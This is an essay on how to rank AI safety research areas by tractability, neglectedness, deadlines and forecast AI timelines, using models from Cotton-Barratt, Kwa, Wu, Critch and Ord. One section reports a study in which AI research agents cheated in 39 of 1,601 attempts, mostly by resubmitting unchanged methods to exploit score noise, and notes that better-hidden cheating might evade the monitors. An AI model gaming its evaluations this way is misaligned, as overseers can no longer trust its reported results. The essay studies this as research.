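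The evidence from real fields is indirect. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear in time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that this happens in science, where the number of first-rate discoveries rose steadily while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt derived the prediction before he came across Rescher's work, which makes the match somewhat stronger evidence than if he had fitted a theory to data he already had. He adds that new drug approvals in the United States have also been roughly linear in time despite exponentially growing spending, though he admits that other causes may have contributed.

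He also cites experience curves, the tendency of unit costs to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. These fit the law if learning grows with production and if the effects of separate improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. His most distant example is survey evidence that quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. This may show that people buy the cheapest improvements first, but it is weak evidence about research.

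This evidence doesn't distinguish a logarithm very well from other slowly flattening curves. If progress were proportional to the fourth root of resources, and resources grew by 3% a year, yearly progress would be only about 25% higher after 30 years than at the start. An increase that small could easily go unnoticed in counts of "first-rate" discoveries, which depend on somebody's judgement of what is first-rate.

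One of the studies Cotton-Barratt mentions suggests a different curve for young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. The difference matters for AI safety because most of its areas are young. If an area grows from 20 researchers to 400, the value of adding one more falls by a factor of 20 under logarithmic returns, but only by about 4.5 under square-root returns. This is weak evidence, since the number of first-rate contributors may not be a good proxy for progress, but it's a reason not to penalise a young area too heavily for attracting people.

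Where researchers have measured a field's progress, they can use the law to estimate its tractability from that record. In Cotton-Barratt's example, if spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. AI safety has no agreed measure like life expectancy, so estimates of its tractability have to rely on judgement.

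### Why tractability varies less than the other factors

Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that, if returns are logarithmic, problems people seriously consider rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100, while importance and neglectedness can differ by far more. He starts with a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. One doubling would be certain to solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of being solved. Kwa thinks that a thousand times the resources would give humanity a much better chance than that on most solvable problems, including very hard ones such as the Riemann hypothesis.

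The box model gives an even narrower range. The chance that the next doubling solves the problem is $\ln 2/\ln(y/z)$, where $z$ is the work done so far and $y$ is the most work the problem might need. If the problem might need up to 100 times the work done so far, the chance is 15%. If it might need up to a million times as much, the chance is still 5%. For the chance to be 1%, $y$ would have to be about $10^{30}$ times $z$. So a person who gives a problem a 1% chance per doubling must suspect that it has no solution, or that nobody has any idea how to attack it, and not only that it is hard.

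Kwa's claim also needs roughly logarithmic returns, a problem that somebody could solve in principle, and a plan of attack. Teleportation fails the last two conditions, which is why hardly any physicists work on it. The claim fails where returns are close to linear. For example, each lorryload cleared from a heap of rubbish takes about the same work, so doubling the work done so far clears almost none of the heap near the start, but clears all the rest at the halfway point.

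The claim is mainly useful for comparing very different causes, such as malaria and AI, whose resources may differ by a factor of thousands. It is less useful within AI safety. The field has about 600 full-time researchers, so two of its areas can hardly differ in size by much more than a factor of 100, and a fifty-fold difference in tractability could outweigh most differences in headcount. Someone choosing between these areas therefore can't treat tractability as roughly constant and rank them by importance and size alone.

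The hundredfold limit can also mislead people when an area's definition changes. Suppose someone widens the definition to include problems that are 1,000 times as important but that nobody can do anything about. Importance rises a thousandfold, neglectedness hardly changes, and tractability falls a thousandfold. A chooser who assumes that tractability can't have fallen by more than 100 times will conclude that the area has become at least ten times as good a place for money, although the next grant would pay for exactly the same work as before.

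### Where the model breaks down

Some safety problems may have no solution, and the box assumes that every problem has one. Let $q$ be the chance, before work starts, that the problem is solvable. The chance of success from the next unit, after $z$ units have failed, becomes

$$\frac{q}{z\,[\ln(y/x)-q\ln(z/x)]}.$$

With $x=1$, $y=10{,}000$ and $q=0.5$, the chance of success is 0.072% at $z=100$ and 0.0087% at $z=1{,}000$. Past failures make the problem look less likely to be solvable, and harder if it is. The chance that a solution exists drops from a half to a third after 100 researcher-years and to a fifth after 1,000. Ten times as much past work now divides the chance of success by 8.3, compared with 5 before. The formula also depends on the lower limit $x$ again, because someone who expected an easy solution should be more discouraged by not finding one.

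People comparing research areas may also know that a problem needs some minimum of routine work. When the Covid pandemic began, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, since delivering doses to billions of people has a large and predictable cost. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a routine part of 1,000 units and a second part of unknown difficulty. The task can't be finished in fewer than 1,000 units, and only work beyond those counts towards the second part. If people have put in 1,100 units in total and the second part might need up to 10,000, the next unit has a 0.22% chance of success. Using the totals of 1,100 and 11,000 in the formula would give 0.04%. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which forecasts AGI from the effort that has so far failed to produce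 it, can make a similar allowance for a minimum wait.

Researchers may instead know the maximum amount of work a problem could need. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly succeed after 100,000 units of work, the probability distribution for $D$ is spread over the values below 100,000, with a spike at 100,000. Returns are roughly logarithmic while researchers look for a shortcut, but quite different once they give up and use the slow method.

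Researchers can infer from failure that $D$ is greater than $z$ only if they would have recognized success. This is a serious problem in alignment, where a method may look sound on present systems and fail on later ones, or may work without anyone being able to show it. If nobody can tell whether a method works, the chooser can't rule out values of $D$ below $z$. In the example with $x=1$ and $y=10{,}000$, there is then a 50% chance that the first 100 researcher-years were already enough, and the chance that the next one crosses the threshold is 0.11%, half the earlier figure. Even crossing it would do little good if developers ignored the result. In such an area, the most useful extra researcher may be one who works on how to test solutions.

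Early work can have rising returns, because a very small effort may have almost no chance of success. The box leaves out this rise because it jumps from no chance below $x$ to its full height just above. To see how long the rise can last, suppose instead that belief about $D$ is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 1,000 researcher-years. If its standard deviation is a factor of ten, the chance of success added by each extra researcher-year, as judged at the outset, rises only until about 5 researcher-years and then falls. If the standard deviation is a factor of three, it rises until about 300. Returns therefore rise only briefly when the difficulty is very uncertain, but someone who knows roughly how big a job is should expect them to rise through much of it. If a project can do nothing without a full team, the chooser should treat the whole team as the unit of extra work.

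The formulas also use only the total number of researcher-years, so ten people working for one year count the same as one person working for ten. That's wrong when each step has to wait for the result of the last. In an invented project, 3 years of steps must happen in order, and then another 60 researcher-years of work can be shared out. Twenty people take $3+60/20=6$ years. Forty people take 4.5 years, which is a quarter less time, while the formulas would predict half. No number of people can finish in less than 3 years. Money can't make up for a late start on this kind of work, and that matters more if dangerous systems arrive early.

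### When a failed approach deserves a second try

In all these versions, a failure changes only the estimate of how much work a problem needs. But researchers who fail usually have two possible explanations, that the problem is hard or that they chose a bad approach. The economics paper *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) works out the best strategy for a person who can't tell which is true.

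The solver in Wu's model can think of a new approach at any time, but doing so lowers its net payoff. Each approach is either valid or flawed. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a constant rate that is higher for an easy problem than for a hard one. The solver divides a fixed amount of effort among the available approaches, and observes only that it hasn't yet succeeded.

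If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to spend a fixed amount of effort on each approach and never return to it. If the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to abandoned approaches. In one of Wu's examples, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides effort between both until 2.25 before trying a third. As the second approach fails, the solver becomes more confident that the first was valid, because the failure suggests that the problem is hard, and even a valid approach may take a long time on a hard problem. The solver also becomes more pessimistic about the problem as a whole, which makes looking for another new idea less attractive.

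Wu also covers problems that may be impossible. If a hard problem is merely slow to solve, the solver never stops looking for new approaches, even if the problem would not have been worth starting had the solver known it was hard. If "hard" means impossible, the solver stops looking for new approaches after a certain number but keeps working on the old ones, since the model attaches no penalty to doing so.

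Total past work isn't enough to judge an area's prospects, because it also matters how many approaches people have tried. Suppose, to use Wu's formulas with invented numbers, that there's an even chance a problem is impossible. If it's solvable, half of all approaches are valid, and a valid approach succeeds at a rate of one per researcher-year. If 12 researcher-years on a single approach have failed, the chance that the problem is solvable is still about a third. If people spread the same 12 years evenly over twelve approaches and all failed, it's about 1%. Cotton-Barratt's formula would treat the two histories alike. An area where everybody has pursued the same idea may be a much better place for a newcomer with a different one than its headcount suggests.

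The model also gives another explanation for falling returns, which doesn't depend on the easiest approaches being tried first. If Wu's solver knows how hard the problem is, each new approach has the same chance of success, however many have failed. The expected chance falls only because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. With just two possible levels of difficulty, the expected chance would eventually level off at the rate for a hard problem. For it to keep falling like $1/z$ over many factors of ten, the possible rates have to be spread just as widely, as in Fallenstein and Mennen's justification for the Pareto distribution.

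Wu's results are theoretical, with no test against research records. They concern one solver with a fixed amount of effort, so they don't show how much a second researcher would add. Wu leaves competition between solvers with overlapping ideas for later work. The case in the paper closest to a funder's position is an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of success and can't see which approaches the entrepreneur is pursuing. The entrepreneur bears the whole burden of coming up with new ideas but gets only part of the reward, and so stays with each approach too long. Safety researchers are seldom paid a share of the value of their success, but changing approach can require months of learning and leave a gap in their publications. A funder who supports them through that change could get more out of the researchers already in an area.

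## What others would do without the extra work

Extra research often only brings a result forward, because somebody else would have reached it later. Most solutions go on being useful, so Cotton-Barratt values research on a problem by how much sooner it brings the solution. An exception he mentions is breaking a cipher to read a single message, when nobody expects to need the technique again.

### The value of an earlier solution

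A funder who expects to be the problem's only funder can compare spending a dollar now with spending it next year. Waiting earns interest at a rate $i$. If the problem's difficulty is unknown, a dollar spent now has a chance of about $k/z$ of bringing the solution a year sooner, where $z$ is the total spent so far and $k$ measures tractability. If a year's use of the solution is worth $B$, spending now is the better choice until $z$ reaches $kB/i$. With 3% interest and an even chance of success before total spending grows a thousandfold, Cotton-Barratt estimates this threshold at roughly twice the annual benefit.

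Most areas of AI safety have several funders. Suppose other people will keep funding work on the problem until they solve it, whatever the chooser does, and will be spending $R$ dollars a year when they do. An extra dollar now means total spending reaches the required amount sooner, by the time the others would have taken to spend that dollar, which is $1/R$ years. If $R$ is 5 billion, the extra dollar brings the solution forward by about six thousandths of a second.

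Nobody knows when the solution will come, so the gain has to be averaged over the possible dates. Let spending grow at a constant rate $f$, so that it is $Re^{ft}$ after $t$ years and the total so far is $z=R/f$. Let $p$ be the chance of success by the time the total reaches $y$, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $z$ and $y$, as in the box model. The total grows exponentially, so it moves along that scale at a steady pace and reaches $y$ after $T=\ln(y/z)/f$ years. The chance of success is therefore $p/T$ in each year, and the expected gain from one extra dollar is

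$$\int_0^T\frac{p}{T}\cdot\frac{B}{Re^{ft}}\,dt=\frac{pB}{R\ln(y/z)}\left(1-\frac{z}{y}\right).$$

The growth rate has dropped out. For a given $y/z$, faster growth brings success nearer, but it also makes the extra dollar a smaller part of the spending at any later date, and the two effects cancel. The bracket is close to 1 when $y$ is much larger than $z$. Cotton-Barratt leaves it out, which gives his first-pass estimate:

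$$\frac{pB}{R\ln(y/z)}.$$

His example is nuclear fusion, and *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* shows where the numbers come from. A quick search put annual spending at $1.5 billion, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. The annual benefit of $1,000 billion is a guess, a little over 1% of the world economy. He assumed a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it has been so far. In billions of dollars, the sum is

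$$\frac{0.5\times1000}{5\times\ln 100}\approx22,$$

or about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. If success at even odds needed 10,000 times the past spending, the answer would still be $11. Using the unadjusted $1.5 billion would raise it to $72, so the estimate of what others spend matters more here than the guess about difficulty.

The formula rests on six assumptions:

- Other funders don't change their plans in response to the extra money until somebody solves the problem.
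- The solution arrives all at once.
- Its value in a given year doesn't depend on how long people have had it.
- Spending has grown exponentially and will continue to grow at the same rate.
- The difficulty follows the box model.
- The yearly benefit, discounted to the present, stays the same. This is plausible for a discovery that raises the output of the whole economy by a fixed percentage.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the assumptions usually throw the answer off by no more than a factor of two or three. The formula also only works if there is a real chance of a solution within a decade or two. It leaves out a second, smaller gain, which is that an early solution frees the money other people would have spent finishing the job. If that money does 80% as much good as the chooser's own, and fusion spending grows at the rate of interest, this adds about 9 cents to the $22.

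### When the solution has to come in time

Fusion power would be welcome in any year, but a method for controlling a dangerous AI system does little good if it arrives after the system. Suppose the method must be ready by a fixed date and that having it by then is worth $W$. Let $Z$ be the total work that others will have done by that date. One more researcher-year makes a difference only if the problem needs more than $Z$ and no more than $Z+1$. Under the box model, the value of the extra year is therefore

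$$\frac{pW}{Z\ln(y/z)}.$$

Neglectedness is now $1/Z$. A method found five years before the deadline scores the same as one found the day before. The work done so far and the people now in the area matter mainly because they contribute to $Z$.

The numbers in this example are invented. Both problems are certain to be solved within 10,000 researcher-years of work, and the deadline is six years away.

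| | Area C | Area D |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years so far | 50 | 200 |
| Researchers in the first year | 10 | 40 |
| Later growth | doubles each year | none |
| Researcher-years by the deadline | 680 | 440 |
| Chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference | 0.028% | 0.058% |

C has a quarter of D's researchers and a quarter of its past work, but it will have had more work than D by the deadline. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth twice as much in D. The first-pass estimate, which uses present staff, would instead put C ahead by a factor of three. If the deadline were only two years away, most of C's new researchers would arrive too late to contribute, and C would be the better choice by a factor of 2.6.

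So an area that few people work on now isn't neglected if many will work on it before the deadline. To use this version of neglectedness, the chooser has to forecast who will work on what.

### Who will pay anyway

In 2020, Critch forecast what others would do without the extra work. His clearest case is robustness to changing conditions. Technology companies can't sell AI products that fail when their surroundings change, so they have a strong short-term reason to pay for this research. So an altruist who adds a researcher is probably speeding up work that the companies would have funded anyway.

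This argument covers only the kind of robustness that helps sell products. A company has much less reason to pay for protection against a failure that its customers will never notice, or one that harms other people instead. Critch himself found hardly any work on the robustness of whole institutions or societies. One paper he recommended on the subject had eight citations when he wrote.

He scored ten areas for neglect, with higher scores for more neglected areas:

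| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
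| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Commercial demand explains several of the forecasts. Advertisers need to know what people want, so Critch expected preference learning to stay crowded. He also thought companies would come to need interpretability to speed up their product development. But he expected them to keep neglecting side effects, because the law is better at punishing harm from one responsible party than harm from many parties acting together.

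The scores reflect more than size. Critch calls interpretability neglected relative to its value, and he scored human-robot interaction partly by how far it fell short of the size he wanted. On size alone he would have given it 4, 3 and 2. Multiplying these scores by a separate score for importance therefore counts some of the importance twice.

### How the forecasts look so far

The most detailed count of staff is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists safety organisations and estimates the number of full-time researchers at each. Its entries add up to about 122 people in interpretability, a fifth of the roughly 600 in technical safety. All ten of the interpretability organisations it lists were founded in 2021 or later. This supports Critch's forecast that interpretability would fill up with researchers. However, the count puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers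 under interpretability, and some of them surely work on other things.

Preference learning has grown even faster, at least in its most commercial form. *A genealogy of AI safety* tracks preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its proxy count rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the method became standard in machine learning. Critch's score of 0 for 2030 looks right for this kind of work but wrong for assistance games, which are still a tiny area.

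Critch forecast that agent foundations would become slightly less neglected, but it seems to have become more neglected. In 2020 he estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 2025 count lists the institute's technical work as ending in 2024 and classes the institute as an advocacy group after that. Only eight people remain in the category, across three organisations.

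The same count includes 11 people in multi-agent alignment, which doesn't fit a forecast of 0 very well. But Critch was forecasting for all of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Most people in that field aren't trying to make anything safer, so they don't appear in a list of safety organisations, and the field can be popular even if very few people work on a safety problem within it.

Robustness, the area with the clearest commercial argument, is the hardest to check. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts research on attacks in a miscellaneous category and leaves out the engineers who make ordinary products reliable. For accountability, the nearest figure is funding for AI governance, which *A genealogy of AI safety* puts at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023. This suggests that accountability has become less neglected, but policy work isn't the technical research Critch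 had in mind. I found no comparable figures for the other four areas.

The staff numbers are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader inferred from past upward revisions that the total might be too low by 50–100%. Such an undercount would matter less for comparing areas than for estimating the total, unless the missing people are concentrated in a few areas.

Growth rates are at least as useful as headcounts. In the same analysis, the number of technical safety staff grows by 21% a year. If an area has always grown at that rate and continues to do so, the total work done in it will be 2.6 times as large in five years. At 50% a year, it would be 7.6 times as large. Two areas with equal past work could therefore differ by about a factor of three in total work, and so in neglectedness, by a deadline five years away.

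### When other funders respond

The comparison so far has assumed that other people carry on with their plans whatever the chooser does. Cotton-Barratt thinks this assumption is roughly right but could be wrong in either direction. He suspects that extra money has little effect on other funding at first, may attract more after a while, and may eventually displace some as other funders see that the best opportunities have gone. He had no data on this and asked for some.

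A small formula shows what is at stake. Let one more researcher in the area do $m$ units of good, and let other funders respond by moving $c$ researchers into it, or out of it if $c$ is negative. Each of those researchers would do $u$ units of good in the funders' next-best use. The total effect of the chooser's researcher is

$$m+c(m-u).$$

In both of the cases below, $m$ is 10 and $u$ is 4, which are invented figures.

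Critch hopes that extra work on human-robot interaction would crowd others in. He thinks there is more than a 1% chance that AI research as a whole would shift towards this area if 100 more researchers made that shift their goal. Suppose the chance is exactly 1% with them and zero without them, and that the shift would move 10,000 people (another invented figure). The expected number of recruits is then 100, or one per original researcher, so $c=1$ and each original researcher does 16 units of good. This subtracts the good the recruits would have done elsewhere. Without that subtraction, the figure would be 20.

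As an example of crowding out, suppose an altruist pays an outside researcher to work on a robustness method that a company needs. The company expects this work and cuts its team by 0.8 of a post, so $c=-0.8$. The altruist's researcher now does 5.2 units of good. If the company spends the savings on something of no altruistic value, $u$ is 0 and the total falls to 2 units. Displacement does less damage when the other funder has a good second choice, and it is a gain if that second choice is better than the area.

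When a method is needed by a deadline, only responses that happen before then count. If the method is needed within five years, a grant gets no credit for inspiring a new research community ten years later.

### Work that AI systems may soon do

AI systems might also do the work. If they can do a piece of safety research cheaply next year, a person who does it now brings it forward by a year. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested such agents on ten better-known problems, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

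For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose their next attempt. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement.

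Several rules were meant to prevent empty gains. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a monitor checked their code before each run. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents, and tested further with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out a model's bad behaviour.

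Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten problems. The leading method for each problem also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results on Petri improved in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a person, a full run by five agents costs about $960, excluding processors, and an eight-hour human proposal costs $1,200.

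Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans submitted an idea once and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one. The result is good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many methods, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than humans.

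In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had read the same human literature and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods were versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though this was tried only once.

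A final experiment was closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising its Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

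The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case noise raised its score. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to hide its cheating might succeed, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" failures better describes what the agents could handle.

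The human work that loses the most value is inventing and tuning training methods for failures that already have good benchmarks. In the deadline formula, the agents' work is part of $Z$. If agents add the equivalent of 4,400 researcher-years to area D's 440, one more human researcher-year there is worth an eleventh of what it was. This assumes that the agents' work can replace human work, which is most plausible where a computer can score the result.

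Finding new failures and building tests for them becomes more valuable, because people had to choose the benchmarks before the agents had anything to improve on. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. Once a person turns one of these failures into a reliable test, agents can make hundreds of cheap attempts to fix it.

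People are also needed to judge what the results mean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful system to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much those reveal. Training on human approval tends to leave uncorrected the mistakes that reviewers miss.

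Combining the evidence is hard for a similar reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies find a system safe and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model may share many such assumptions, and they can produce papers much faster than people can check them.

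Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this judgement, and they worry that the agents will do it badly without anyone noticing. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve the methods for checking AI work, so some evaluation work may also need less human effort. A person who moves into evaluation is safer choosing the parts where nobody can yet score an answer automatically.

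A single research area can include both work that AI agents can replace and work that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result among the tasks with clear standards of success, and much of agent foundations consists of proofs. Many agents could soon be working on those proofs alongside the area's eight remaining researchers. There is no such standard for deciding which theorems would help us understand a real AI system, and an extra person who is good at that would probably still be hard to replace.

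## How the arrival date of the risk changes the ranking

Nobody knows when AI systems will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades. The deadline formula, however, assumed a known date by which a safety method had to be ready. The risk's arrival date affects the ranking because some research takes many years to become useful, and because other people will do much more work if there is more time.

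### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in a 2014 essay when work on existential risk does the most good. He gives one reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that another risk was greater, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

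Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they aren't, which does more good the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill, influence or organisation that need little upkeep. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, such as by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought that one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that growing too fast may change a movement's values or make it collapse.

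A hundredfold return takes a long time. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour spent growing it yields about 95 hours of work after 25 years, but only 2.5 hours after five. When Ord was writing, the median expert in a survey of 174 expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most specialised research until later, which assumed there would still be time to do that research.

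The last consideration is that research needs an early start if its steps have to happen in order (serial depth). Ord was least certain about this one. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He also allowed for some early research on specific risks if it shows whether a risk is credible, makes the subject academically respectable, or gives a movement something concrete to rally around. Dangerous-capability evaluation is a good example of research that shows whether a risk is credible, because finding out what models can do also helps people in other areas decide where to work.

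### Soon or later

Ord later added a reason for early research that he had overlooked, and credited Cotton-Barratt with it. If the danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's work matters more. Cotton-Barratt then compared two problems, one where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Researchers who expect the first would look for solutions directly, and might make assumptions about what kind of AI is coming so they can solve at least some cases, while those who expect the second have time to recruit.

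As before, $p(X)$ is the chance of facing problem $X$. Let $r(X)$ be the total work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution, and $n(X)$ the relevance of work done now, which allows for nearsightedness. If returns are logarithmic, one more unit of work raises the chance of success in proportion to $n(X)/r(X)$. The value of work on $S$ relative to work on $L$ is then

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

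Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute, eight for the first ratio below and five for each of the others.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the time of need, later ÷ soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

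Multiplying the medians gives $0.22\times1.5\times10=3.3$, so work aimed at early AI does about three times as much good as work aimed at later AI, even though these researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

This direct-work model assumes that research done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model in which existing work attracts more. Suppose people have done $h$ units of work on a problem so far, and the total grows at a constant rate $g$. When they need a solution at time $T$, the total is $he^{gT}$. One extra unit today raises it to $(h+1)e^{gT}$, which increases the logarithm by about $1/h$. This increase doesn't depend on $T$, because the extra unit and everybody else's work grow by the same factor. The value of work on early AI relative to later AI is therefore the probability ratio times the ratio of work done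 so far, or $0.22\times3=0.66$, so work on later AI is worth about 1.5 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concludes that research aimed at later AI is useful mainly because it draws in more people, and that researchers should design it with that in mind.

### How much the estimates can bear

Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably nobody gave all the lowest estimates or all the highest. But the estimates of total work are enough to reverse the answer by themselves. With the other two inputs at their medians, they move the result from 0.46 to 9.9. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt concludes that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project of either kind can beat a typical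 project of the other. That is fair, but it doesn't help much to choose between two typical projects.

Uncertainty about the total work $r$ should change the answer, because the model uses the average of $1/r$, not one divided by the average of $r$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people will do either 5,000 or 50,000 researcher-years of work on later AI, with equal probability. The average is 27,500, but the average of $1/r$ is about three times as large as $1/27{,}500$. Most of the expected value of an extra researcher comes from the case where people do only 5,000 researcher-years of work.

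The model also relies heavily on logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt points out. If progress grew with the square root of total work, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2 and the result would fall from 3.3 to about 1.

A more basic objection is that extra work in a neglected scenario may be hopeless. Suppose a problem's difficulty follows the bell curve used earlier, on a logarithmic scale and centred on 1,000 researcher-years, and that people will do 50 researcher-years of work if AI comes early and 500 if it comes late (all invented figures). If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, one more researcher-year adds 4.5 times as much to the chance of success in the early case as in the late one. If it is a factor of three, the extra year adds 3.4 times as much in the late case as in the early one, because 50 researcher-years are then almost certain to fall far short. The argument for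 working on early scenarios therefore depends on a real chance that the problem is fairly easy. The wider curve seems the better description, given how little anyone knows about the difficulty of alignment, but a person with firm reasons to think alignment is very hard should put less effort into the early scenarios.

### The probabilities in 2026

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt could write that almost everyone thought AI much more likely to come later than soon. Forecasters no longer agree on that. Counting from 2026, "soon" ends in 2046 and "later" in 2096, and three sets of forecasts give these probability ratios:

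- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Both dates suppose that it arrives before 2100. About half the probability falls on each side, so the ratio is roughly 1.
- Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the median and the upper end, puts 62% before 2046 and another 24% before 2096. The ratio is about 2.6.
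- Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, 76% of the probability falls before January 2037, so the ratio is at least 3.2.

Forecasts of the arrival date differ partly because they are for different milestones. The institute's experts were forecasting AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Ord means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an earlier milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved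 from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and the project's next update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. A safety researcher should pick the milestone after which their own work would come too late.

All three ratios are far above the 2015 ratio of 0.22. The other medians from 2015 can't be carried over, but if they were unchanged, the direct-work model would favour the "soon" scenario by a factor of 15 to 48.

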